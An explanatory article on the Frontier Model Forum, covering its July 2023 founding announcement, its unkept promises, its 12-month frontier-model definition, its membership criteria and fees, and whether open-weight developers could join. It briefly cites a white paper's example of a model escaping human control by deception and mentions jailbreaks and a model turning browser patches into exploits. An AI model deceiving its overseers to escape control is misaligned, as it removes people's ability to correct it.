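# The Frontier Model Forum: its founding terms and who may join

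## What did the four companies announce in July 2023?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which several of the largest AI developers cooperate on the safety of their most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Member firms' fees fund its work, which includes guidance on testing and securing AI models and a channel for members to warn one another of threats. The Forum is a form of self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules and applies them to itself without legal force.

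A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4, which could write essays, translate and program, was one in 2023. Even a strong chess engine is not a frontier model, because it does only one thing. The best model of one year is unremarkable a year or two later, so the label moves to newer models. Lawmakers have since tied the label to the amount of computation used in training, with thresholds of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in EU law and 10²⁶ in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The four companies gave no number and defined frontier models as large models that can do many kinds of task and are more capable than "the most advanced existing models". The Forum has since replaced that definition.

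### The setting

President Biden and Vice President Harris had already convened the four founders' chief executives in May 2023, according to the White House's fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The same four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, agreed to a set of voluntary safety promises, the White House commitments, on 21 July, the day of the fact sheet. Eight more companies signed up that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

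The full text of the July commitments (White House, 2023) has eight points. Among other things, the companies promised to have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to guard unreleased models against theft, to label AI-generated sound and images, and to publish reports on what their new models can and cannot do. The promises about particular models cover only models more powerful than any released at the time. The companies meant all the commitments to last until binding rules on the same issues came into force.

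Two of the eight points bear directly on the Forum. In the second, the companies promised the government that they would "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. Four of the seven carried out that promise five days later by announcing the Forum. In the eighth, the companies agreed to support AI that helps with great social problems, such as climate change, the prevention and early detection of cancer, and the fight against cyber threats. The Forum's fourth founding objective includes the same examples in the same words. Both texts also include a phrase about helping people understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of the technology. Either the founders copied the wording from their earlier commitments, or both texts came from a common draft.

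In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ee and O'Brien thought that the launch lent weight to the commitments. They noted that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were missing and thought it unclear whether the three would ever join. They also thought the White House's approval of information sharing might ease researchers' worry that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, would hinder cooperation on safety.

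The seven signatories had no common position on whether to give models away. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. Many people call this "open source", though strictly that term also requires open code and information about the training data. Meta had released some of its most advanced models this way. Ee and O'Brien wrote that most of the others were more reluctant and sometimes cited the danger of misuse. The signatories agreed only that developers should release weights intentionally and after considering the security risks. The Forum's founders did not mention the subject in their announcement.

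On the day of the White House meeting, Fortune (2023) reported that EU lawmakers were negotiating a broad AI law and that the UN Secretary-General had welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper from earlier in July by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), argued for going beyond voluntary measures. It defined frontier AI by its danger, as highly capable foundation models (models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include a model that enables a non-expert to make a biological weapon and one that escapes human control by deception. The Forum's founders adopted the word "frontier" but defined it by capability alone.

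The white paper gives three reasons for regulation. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, even after release. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model already in use. Models also spread. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on application in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues called industry self-regulation "an important first step" but judged that it would probably not be enough alone, since standards help only if companies comply with them. They wanted governments to have visibility into AI development and the means to enforce standards, possibly through licences. They still saw a role for self-regulation because voluntary standards often become the basis for law.

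The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. None were from Anthropic, but the acknowledgements include Anthropic's Jack Clark and Michael Sellitto, who both later became directors of the Forum, and Chris Meserole, who later became its head. The authors stressed that being listed on the paper did not mean that a person or their employer endorsed every claim in it. Still, the authorship matters when judging the Forum, because it shows that people close to its founding had access that month to a paper that treated a body of this kind as a first step.

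### The text of 26 July

The companies published a joint statement, the founding announcement, which appeared on Google's blog as Google's *Frontier Model Forum* and which Anthropic (2023) put out as a press release. It has four core objectives:

1. to advance AI safety research, so as to promote responsible development, reduce risks and enable independent, standardised evaluations of models;
2. to identify best practices for developing and deploying frontier models, and to help the public understand the technology;
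3. to share knowledge about trust and safety risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies;
4. to support applications of AI to society's greatest challenges, with the climate, cancer and cyber examples from the White House text.

The founders chose three areas of work for the first year. The first was sharing best practices, with a focus on safety standards. The second was research on six topics, including adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands inputs designed to make it fail), mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks too large or too difficult for people to check unaided). Its first product was to be a public library of tests and benchmarks. The third was sharing information among companies and governments through secure channels, modeled on cybersecurity, where someone who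 discovers a flaw customarily tells those who can fix it before making it public. None of the three areas covered the fourth objective, which had no plan even at the start.

The founders opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, demonstrate a strong commitment to the safety of those models, and are willing to contribute to the joint work.

The founding announcement also promised an advisory board, "representing a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", to help guide strategy. The founders would set up a charter, governance and funding, and a working group and an executive board would lead this work. They planned to consult civil society and governments "in the coming weeks" on the Forum's design. They also offered to support international efforts, such as the G7's work on AI, and to collaborate with existing groups such as the Partnership on AI.

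The companies gave the Forum no power to inspect or penalise its members. This makes it a mild form of self-regulation, and three of its four founders now want something more formal. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The planned body is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 and had first wanted a body under federal oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what it could do to a firm that breaks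 the rules.

### What became of the promised institutions

The founders incorporated the Forum in Delaware in 2023 as a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations. These organizations promote a common interest of their members. They are not charities, but they pay no income tax on their dues, and they may lobby. The Forum says on its website that it does not lobby and that its work benefits the public. Its first tax return, for July 2023 to June 2024, is consistent with the claim about lobbying, since it reported none beyond a $2,000 in-house allowance. The Forum does advise governments publicly, through written comments to federal agencies and, in June 2026, testimony to a House subcommittee.

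On 25 October 2023 the founders named Chris Meserole the first executive director, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Meserole had directed the initiative on AI and emerging technology at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The same day, the Forum also announced a research fund and published the first paper from a technical working group, on the meaning of red-teaming. Meserole ran the Forum without staff until the first employee joined in March 2024.

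The executive board also exists, but it is called the operating board. According to the Forum's first tax return, republished on the website Siviq, each voting member appoints one director. In the year the return covers, the directors were Anna Makanju of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Nicklas Lundblad of Google and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic. Anthropic's Jack Clark had left the board in October 2023. By the time of the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), there were six directors, one from each member firm. Judging by their titles, most of them work on policy or public affairs.

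No charter or bylaws for the Forum appear to be public, and neither is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a list that runs to July 2026. US non-profits must state on their tax return whether and how they make their governing documents public. The Forum replied that it had spent the year "developing these foundational governing documents and policies", and referred readers to two pages of its website. Some governing documents therefore presumably exist, and the Forum mentions one in the return, a conflict-of-interest policy that every director must sign each year. The closest public substitute for a charter is the founding announcement, a press release that the members can depart from without formally amending anything.

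In July 2023 the four companies promised an advisory board, which Anthropic listed among the four points at the top of the press release. In October they promised it again, still "over the coming months". On a 2024 version of its website, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that a global advisory board, with leaders from academia and civil society, "will" inform its work. That sentence is missing from the current page, the 2025 annual report lists no such board, and there is no public sign that the Forum ever appointed one. The research fund had an advisory committee with independent experts, but that committee advised only on the fund. This is the most serious of the broken promises, because the advisory board would have been the only permanent place in the Forum's structure for people whom the member firms do not employ.

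The founders promised to consult civil society and governments on the "design" of the Forum, but there is little trace of that consultation. An early page of the Forum's website repeated the promise almost word for word, but said the consultation would be about the Forum's "work". The Forum's list of publications includes no report on the results of any consultation.

### From four objectives to three mandates

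The Frontier Model Forum now lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information on the subject. These come from the first three objectives of 2023. The fourth, support for applications to problems such as climate change and cancer, was still part of the mission when Meserole took over in October 2023 but had disappeared by the 2024 version of the website. All that remains of it is a clause about keeping AI safe so that it can "meet society's most pressing needs".

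The Forum lost little by dropping this aim. Its member firms have strong commercial reasons to find uses for their models without a safety body's help, and the White House commitments that each founder had signed still included a promise to support such uses. Promoting a technology while assessing its dangers is also an awkward double role, and the Forum is better off without it.

Smaller changes in wording fit the same pattern. Half of the second objective was to help the public understand AI, which no mandate now mentions. In 2024 the Forum aimed to advance "independent research", but the current version omits "independent" and adds "security" alongside "safety" throughout. The removal of "independent" may mean little, since the Forum still gives grants to outside researchers.

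The Forum has also narrowed the range of risks it addresses, and this change matters more. In 2023 the founders spoke of "a wide range of potential risks" and of trust and safety, a term technology companies use for everyday harms such as fraud and abuse. The Forum now concentrates on significant risks to public safety and security, above all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. That choice is defensible for a small organisation, with revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, and these risks are close to the ones Anderljung and colleagues had in mind. But discrimination and privacy, which all four founders had promised the White House they would study, are now outside the Forum's main concerns.

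## What must a company show to join, and who decides?

The Forum has rewritten its entry rules as well as its aims. In the founding announcement, Google and its three partners required applicants to have frontier models, be committed to safety "through technical and institutional approaches" and be willing to contribute, but did not say what would count as proof. The first requirement also relied on a definition of "frontier model" that no released model could meet for long.

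### What counts as a frontier model

The founders defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", and they required members to deploy such models. Read literally, the definition excludes every existing model, including GPT-4, which was among the most advanced in July 2023. A company that built a better model would have had a frontier model only until it was released and became an existing model itself. On this reading, none of the four founding companies met their own requirement for membership.

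They cannot have meant that. Perhaps "currently" referred to July 2023, so that any model better than GPT-4 would qualify permanently. But then the threshold would never rise, and most serious developers would meet it within a few years. The idea probably came from the White House commitments, which used a similar threshold for the promises about particular models. It makes sense there, since a promise to test a model before release concerns a model that is not out yet, but it is a poor test for membership.

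The Forum had replaced the definition by September 2024, and the new one is still on its *Our mission* page. For membership purposes, a frontier model is now a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use a range of ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities, which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm. The Forum says it deliberately set the definition wider than the current state of the art to bring in more organisations that could contribute to its work.

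On a given date, a model is a frontier model if it beats the best score among the other models that were already in wide use 12 months earlier. The comparison excludes models that came into wide use later, however well they score.

Take three invented models, each with a single score out of 100, and suppose that every other model scores below 60.

| Model | In wide use since | Score | Frontier model until |
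|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 January 2024 | 60 | 1 September 2025 |
| Birch | 1 September 2024 | 75 | a better model has been in wide use for 12 months |
| Cedar | 1 February 2025 | 68 | 1 September 2025 |

Cedar is worse than Birch when it is released, but it still qualifies because Birch has been in use for only five months. Cedar has to beat only Alder, which is 13 months old. On 1 September 2025, Birch reaches 12 months and 75 becomes the score to beat. Cedar and Alder both stop being frontier models that day, seven months after Cedar's release and 20 months after Alder's. If Cedar's developer had waited until October 2025 to release it, Cedar would never have qualified.

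The standard is therefore the best model of a year earlier, and several companies can exceed it at once. The faster models improve, the further a qualifying model can trail the current leader. A frontier model can trail by almost five points if the best score rises by five points a year, and by almost thirty if it rises by thirty. By contrast, a model above one of the legal computing thresholds that Rijo describes stays above it unless lawmakers change the threshold.

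The Forum names no benchmarks and gives no method for combining them, so a model that leads in programming and trails in chemistry could pass or fail depending on who picks the tests. Its definition accepts either benchmarks or high-risk assessments, so a general-purpose model with middling overall scores might qualify on the strength of one dangerous capability. Models that a company keeps to itself don't count toward the standard applicants must beat, since they are not in wide use, but an applicant could apparently use one to qualify.

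### From a model to a company

The definition classifies models, and the Forum has separate criteria for admitting companies, detailed on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page as of June 2025. An applicant must show evidence that it has the "expertise and resources to develop or deploy at scale frontier AI models", so it does not need to have a frontier model when it applies. Cedar's developer could still be eligible after 1 September 2025 if it had the people, money and computers to build a competitive successor.

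The founders wrote "develop and deploy", but the newer wording is "develop or deploy at scale". A cloud company that runs other firms' frontier models for its customers could therefore qualify without ever training one. The Forum's wording is not consistent. The introduction to the page with the newer wording says the Forum wants members able to "develop and deploy" frontier systems. When the Forum admitted Amazon and Meta in 2024, it said members had to show they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models. This is the loosest of the three versions, because a company can build toward a frontier model without ever completing one. The Forum kept "develop or deploy at scale" in its December 2025 annual report, so that is the best guide to the present rule.

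An outsider can check part of this condition by running public benchmarks on a company's released models. If a company has no qualifying model, deciding whether it has the expertise and resources to make one takes judgement.

### Safety record and contribution

Under the heading "track record of safety", the Forum first requires members to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and to publish their guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. This is the easiest part to check, since anyone can read what a company has published. But the Forum sets no minimum content for the guidelines, so readers must judge for themselves whether they are good enough.

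A company must also have review processes that cover a model's whole life, and must give evidence that these processes "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". This is the most demanding requirement, because it concerns what a company does when safety costs it money. It is also hard to verify, since an outsider may find a published policy that lets a committee stop a launch but cannot easily tell whether the committee would do so. Because of the word "may", a process that has never delayed anything can still pass. An actual delay would be much better evidence, but the Forum does not ask for one.

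A member must also show that it supports AI safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of how frontier AI affects society. Outsiders can check some of this, because testers and researchers often publish their results and name who gave them access or money. They cannot check whether the support is sufficient, because the Forum does not say how much is required. The requirement to support studies of societal impact also goes beyond the Forum's own programme, which now deals mainly with weapons and cyberattacks.

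The last condition is a commitment to take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and to support its safety work financially for at least three years. The public can see little of whether members keep these promises. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. The Forum's membership page from June 2025 did not list signing it as a condition of entry, although the commitment to take part in "activities" might cover it.

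For most of these points, the Forum requires "evidence" without saying what kind, and it does not publish what companies submit. So an outsider can compare a member's public documents with the criteria, but cannot tell why the Forum admitted that member.

### Who decides

A company that wants to join writes to an email address on the membership page. The Forum drew up criteria for new members and "a corresponding application process" in the year to June 2024, according to the tax return that Siviq republished. It has not released a description of that process.

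The Forum's tax return, a Form 990, is still the best guide to who has the power. Asked about members' rights over the board, the Forum wrote that voting members have "the exclusive right to appoint members". Since the question concerns the make-up of the board, this is more likely a clumsy reference to each member's right to appoint a director than a rule for admitting companies. The Forum also answered no when asked whether any governance decisions need the approval of members or anyone else outside the board, so the board probably decides on admission. Whether the board or the members vote, the existing member companies control admission in practice, because they choose the directors.

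One vote on the board may not have belonged to a company. The Forum reported five voting directors on its tax form for that year, though only four firms had a director in place at the end of it. The fifth was apparently Chris Meserole, the executive director, whom the Forum listed as both an officer and a director. It classed four of the five as independent, which here mainly means that the Forum does not pay them. All four worked for member firms. The annual report of December 2025 does not name Meserole among the board members. He may have lost his vote, or the list may leave him out.

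The Forum has not published how many board votes an applicant needs, how long a decision takes, or whether a rejected company gets reasons or can appeal. The voting rule matters most, because if the board has to agree unanimously, any one member can keep out a competitor, whereas under majority rule it would need allies. The members have a legitimate reason to be careful, since a newcomer that signs the information-sharing agreement will learn about weaknesses in their models. They also have a commercial reason to keep some rivals out, and unless the Forum publishes votes or explanations, outsiders can't tell which motive decided a case.

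### The price of entry

The Forum does not publish its fees, but each member may pay $500,000 a year. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the financial year that ended in June 2024, when it had four members for nearly all of the year, and $3 million in the next, when it had six. Equal fees of $500,000 would produce both totals exactly. If so, a new member pays $1.5 million over the minimum commitment of three years.

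The tax return gives this inference some support. It shows exactly $2,000,000 in membership dues, which made up almost all of that year's revenue. It also shows that the Forum was still owed $500,000 at the end of June 2024, which would be one unpaid fee. The $2 million can include that sum because the Forum uses accrual accounting, which means it counts income when it earns it, even if the money arrives later.

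The calculation assumes that Amazon and Meta, which joined about six weeks before the first year ended, began paying fees in the second year. If all six companies had paid equally towards the first $2 million, each would have paid about $333,000. Unequal fees, such as fees based on company size, could also add up to the same totals, but $500,000 is the simplest figure that fits all three numbers.

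At first, the members paid the Forum far more than it spent. In the year to June 2024 it spent about $1.03 million, including $402,000 on pay and benefits, $202,000 on legal fees and $165,000 on advertising. It kept a surplus of about $975,000. Four fees of about $257,000 each would have covered its expenses, although a new organisation has good reason to build up a reserve.

These dues seem to be separate from the AI Safety Fund, a research fund that the four founders and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The tax return shows no grants received or paid in that first year, when another non-profit, the Meridian Institute, was running the fund. The 2025 annual report does not list Amazon or Meta among the fund's supporters, so a company can apparently join the Forum without paying into the fund.

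### Who has joined

The Forum announced its only known admissions, Amazon and Meta, on 20 May 2024. Besides building toward or deploying frontier models, both had to show a record of including safety measures in their development process. The Forum wrote that this was true of "all FMF member firms". But the founders were already members when it drew up the detailed criteria, and it has not said whether anyone assessed the founders.

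The Forum also did not name the models that qualified Amazon and Meta. GPT-4 had been on the market for 14 months when they joined. If the 12-month definition already applied, each company had to have a model better than GPT-4, have a credible path to one, or deploy one made by another company. The announcement does not show which route either company took. Nicole Foster, Amazon's representative on the board in 2025, came from its cloud division, which fits the deployment route but does not prove it.

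The newcomers presumably have the same formal rights as the founders, since the Forum reported having only one class of voting members. The tax return for the year to June 2024 lists no director from either company. By December 2025 both had a board seat, with Polina Zvyagina representing Meta.

That makes six known members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta's membership is in some doubt. In November 2026 the Forum published a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, includes statements from executives of the other five companies but none from Meta. The text of the Forum's home page that month names only the four founders.

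Neither omission is good evidence that Meta has left. Amazon is also missing from the home page, but one of its executives described in the jailbreak announcement how the company helped develop the method. A member can also be absent from a press release for many ordinary reasons. If the three-year minimum applied to Meta when it joined, its commitment runs until at least May 2027. There is no public sign that Meta has left, so it is reasonable to still count it as a member.

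Elon Musk's xAI, the chip maker Nvidia and the French developer Mistral were not represented on the board in December 2025, and there is no public sign that any of them has joined since. The Forum does not publish applications, so any of the three may have applied without success or never applied.

The Forum has not published any rule for removing a member either. It words the criteria as continuing duties that "member firms must" meet, but it mentions no regular review and no penalty for a firm that stops meeting them. The unpublished bylaws may contain an expulsion procedure. If they do, and the board runs it, a company accused of neglecting safety would be judged by its competitors' appointees and possibly its own.

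## Do the rules shut out open-source developers and smaller firms?

To join the Forum, a company must be able to build or run models close to the best in the world, pay perhaps $500,000 a year and win the approval of its competitors. Small developers could fairly call that a closed club. Journalists and analysts complained about the membership from the first day, but mostly for other reasons.

### What people said at the launch

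Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, wrote that the founders had left out Meta and xAI, the company Elon Musk had just started. She thought Meta might have some grounds to complain, since it had advanced models on the way, but that Musk probably did not. She objected mainly that no government could enforce the Forum's rules, which made the Forum "mostly symbolic".

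Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, put the Forum's chance of success at "practically zero", according to ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has ‘almost zero’ chance of achieving goals*. She doubted that fierce competitors could agree on a useful solution and get everyone to adopt it for both open and closed models. Kate Devlin of King's College London welcomed the Forum "in principle" but thought its approach was too narrowly technical, and she warned against conflicts of interest in studying AI's effects on the world.

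Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard and has written a book on lobbying, was more concerned with influence over the law. In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023), he said lawmakers would have to rely on the companies' expertise because outsiders cannot know how a model was built. "Regulators will always be behind," he said. But he considered preventing undue influence the policymakers' responsibility, not the Forum's.

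None of these four spoke up for start-ups or volunteer open-source projects. Only Dupré named companies missing from the Forum, and one of the two, Meta, joined ten months later.

On launch day, a commenter called SammyDMartin wrote under a copy of Google's announcement on a discussion forum that the news "seems much better once I realized that Meta is not on the list". The commenter thought Meta would not give up its riskiest practices, so a group without it probably had meaningful standards. Another reader replied that nobody had excluded Meta and hoped it would improve and join. SammyDMartin agreed that Meta should not stay out forever, but would have suspected that the group was for show if Meta had joined without changing anything. Meta joined in May 2024 and released the weights of its largest Llama model that summer. By the commenter's test, that is a reason for suspicion unless Meta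 changed its safety practices in other ways.

The founders' announcement welcomed other frontier developers, and there is no public evidence that Meta applied in 2023 or that anyone turned it down. Both sides nevertheless assumed that the founders had excluded Meta.

### How a small club could harm outsiders

The complaint on behalf of small developers is stronger than the one about Meta, and it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. Its premise is that leading firms influence everyone else's standards. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects the practices of frontier companies to become a benchmark for the industry, because they lead in capability, market share and resources. Ball supports concentrating on the frontier, so this is not a critic's exaggeration.

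Governments also tend to talk to the largest companies first. In August 2026 the White House gave a selected group of companies a preview of its voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. The White House chose whom to invite, so this is not evidence against the Forum itself. But a government that consults the largest companies first will readily treat a document from six of them as the view of the industry.

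The content of the standards could also put open-weight developers at a disadvantage. A company that serves a model from its own computers can monitor what users ask for, close an abuser's account and withdraw a dangerous model. A developer that has released the weights can do none of this to other people's copies. Ball lists usage monitoring among the safeguards that frontier governance should encourage, but concedes in a footnote that it is often infeasible for open-weight developers. He adds that they cannot guarantee some of the other safeguards either, since a malicious user with the weights can remove a model's protections, often with little computing power. If responsible development is defined to include monitoring, open-weight developers will fall short however careful they are.

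Small firms with no frontier model today also have an interest in the standards the Forum is writing, because those standards may soon apply to them. Ball estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, which puts it within reach of many more developers. He warns that fixed legal thresholds for frontier models will come to cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

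If all this happened, it would be regulatory capture, in which companies shape public rules to benefit themselves when the rules are meant to restrain them. Each step is plausible, but there is no documented case in which a Forum recommendation became law and hurt an open-weight developer.

### Why the members might want it small

The best defence of a narrow membership is that new dangers should appear first in the most capable models, so a firm whose models are two years behind has little to teach the forum about frontier risks. Ball argues that society is least prepared for these new dangers, and that the small number of companies involved makes the problem manageable.

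Secrecy is another reason, since each company that learns about weaknesses in the members' models could leak them. Competitors who share information also risk breaking antitrust law, and Ball thinks they need a third party to handle the exchange. A small body with a signed agreement can do that more easily than an open one with hundreds of members. The Forum publishes much of its other work, so outsiders can read its guidance for free.

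These are good reasons for sharing secrets only within a small group. They are much weaker reasons for letting the same group write best practices, which contain no secrets and affect people outside it. The Forum has a single class of members do both jobs. Outsiders can read the finished standards, but that doesn't replace helping to write them. The Forum could keep the confidential work to the six companies and give outsiders a formal say in the guidance. The advisory board promised in 2023 might have done roughly this.

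### Can an open-weight model pass the capability test?

Releasing models openly does not formally disqualify a developer from membership. The criteria do not mention openness, and Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models when the Forum admitted it. In practice, the question is about open-weight developers, because Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the strict definition of open source requires.

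Whether open-weight models can meet the Forum's 12-month definition depends on how far they trail the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap on 3 December 2026. For each open-weight model, he found the first day that a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Developer | Score | Behind closed models on 3 December |
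|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 337 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) | 323 | 177 days |

The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi led the open-weight models overall and Ergo led the American ones.

Kimi and Ergo would both pass the Forum's test on this index. The first closed model to match Kimi's score was Claude Fable 5.1, released around 1 September 2026, so all the closed models already in use for a year scored lower. Kimi would qualify until about 1 September 2027, when Fable 5.1 reaches 12 months, and Ergo until about 9 June 2027. A model that lags the closed models by less than 12 months always passes, and the shorter the lag, the longer it keeps its status.

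Other measurements give different lags, but the recent ones are all under a year. The research group Epoch AI put the average at four months since January 2026, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The cyber figure matters because the Forum also accepts assessments of high-risk capabilities.

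*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives the least favourable estimate of the lag, at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, since developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. A model ten months behind would still qualify, but only for about two months. The Forum does not specify which tests to use, and that choice could determine whether a developer qualifies for about eight months or only two.

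The leading American open-weight model belongs to a Forum member. OpenAI and Google have also released weights, according to Epoch AI's list of models, but not those of their strongest systems. Meta has moved away from open weights, and in April 2026 it offered its Muse Spark model only as a service. At least four of the six members have released open weights at some point, so the Forum is not made up only of closed developers.

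### Safety procedures, money and discretion

The safety criteria are harder for open-weight developers to meet in practice than their wording suggests. An applicant needs a review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of deployment. An open-weight developer can delay a release, pay outsiders to test the model first and publish its guidelines. After release, it can only stop distributing the model itself, and copies that others have already downloaded stay in use. But the criterion requires only one of the two, so the power to delay is enough.

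Members may still have an honest reason to ask more of such an applicant. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. No company can close the account of someone who does this on their own computers. But open weights also help defenders. After a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, closed AI tools refused to help investigate because they could not tell defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran an earlier version of GLM on its own machines and contained the intrusion, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so it has an interest in promoting them, but the example is fair, and a safety standard that simply counted open release as a failure would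 overlook this benefit to defenders.

The fee excludes fewer companies than it seems to, because a company that can afford to meet the capability criterion can also afford the fee. The estimated fee is small beside the cost of training a frontier model, which Nvidia's Kari Briski called "a major investment most organizations can't make alone" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The fee alone would be prohibitive for a university group or a small non-profit, but such a group would already have failed the capability criterion.

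The members decide in private whom to admit, so a developer could meet every written criterion and still be refused. No refusal is publicly known, but outsiders cannot check how the members use their discretion. The complaint of exclusion is fair on this point even if the members have never abused their power, because they could easily dispel it by publishing their decisions.

### Three kinds of applicant

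EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that trains and releases open models. A lab like this cannot show that it has the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, so the criteria exclude it by design. Whether such a lab has ever applied matters little, because people do not usually apply to a body whose published criteria they plainly don't meet. The exclusion is defensible for the exchange of secrets, but it also keeps useful expertise out of the writing of standards, since outside researchers often know a great deal about testing models without owning a large one.

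It is harder to say whether Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada would qualify. Both train their own large models and release weights. Their open models trail Kimi on Raschka's index, and the decision would depend on how far. The criteria also let an applicant rely on expertise and resources, and Mistral could cite the base model it agreed in March 2026 to build with Nvidia on Nvidia's computers. Either company could probably pay the fee, so admission would then depend on the members' judgement.

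There is no public sign that either company has applied, and they may not want to. Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst said that AI should be "controlled by the people who use it" and called the alternative "tech oligarchy control", according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Someone with that view might see little point in paying to join a group with the largest American companies. The absence of mid-sized firms is therefore weak evidence that the rules exclude them.

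A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek has the opposite problem. It does well on capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found its V4 Pro model only 2.2 months behind the closed models, the smallest gap on record at the time. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A Chinese model 14 months behind would fail the 12-month test, but the recent ones would pass.

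The criteria include no nationality requirement, but it is hard to imagine the members admitting DeepSeek. The US government has accused Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a crackdown on the practice. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, reported in July that the US government was considering a ban on Chinese models, though Mozilla wrote in September that the government had decided against one. Given these tensions, an American company would hardly tell a Chinese competitor how to break its safeguards. DeepSeek would be excluded on political and security grounds, so lower fees or looser capability rules would not change the outcome.

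### The open coalitions

Developers outside the Forum have had other groups to join. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including CERN, NASA, the software company Hugging Face and many universities. The Alliance set out to build safety benchmarks and a catalogue of vetted safety tools, support open models and train people in AI. Its launch announcement mentioned no capability test or required safety record for members. Members would start their own projects, which others could join.

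The AI Alliance's easy entry made it less clear what the group meant by "open". Lazzaro (2023) reports in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate* that IBM's Sriram Raghavan would not define the word when asked and said a working group would look into it. Lazzaro also wondered whether the alliance might benefit large incumbents. Researchers had called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest", and now Meta was helping to decide what the word meant. The alliance's broad membership reduces the risk that the definition will favor large companies, but does not remove it.

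The Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance followed in July 2026. It develops open tools for defending software and AI agents against attack. It had more than 30 companies at the start, according to Uko (2026) in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, and Nvidia has since listed more than 120 partners, including Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere and EleutherAI. Nvidia invited governments, industry and researchers to join and stated no entry requirements. It also urged lawmakers not to impose blanket restrictions on open models, so this alliance is trying to shape the rules too.

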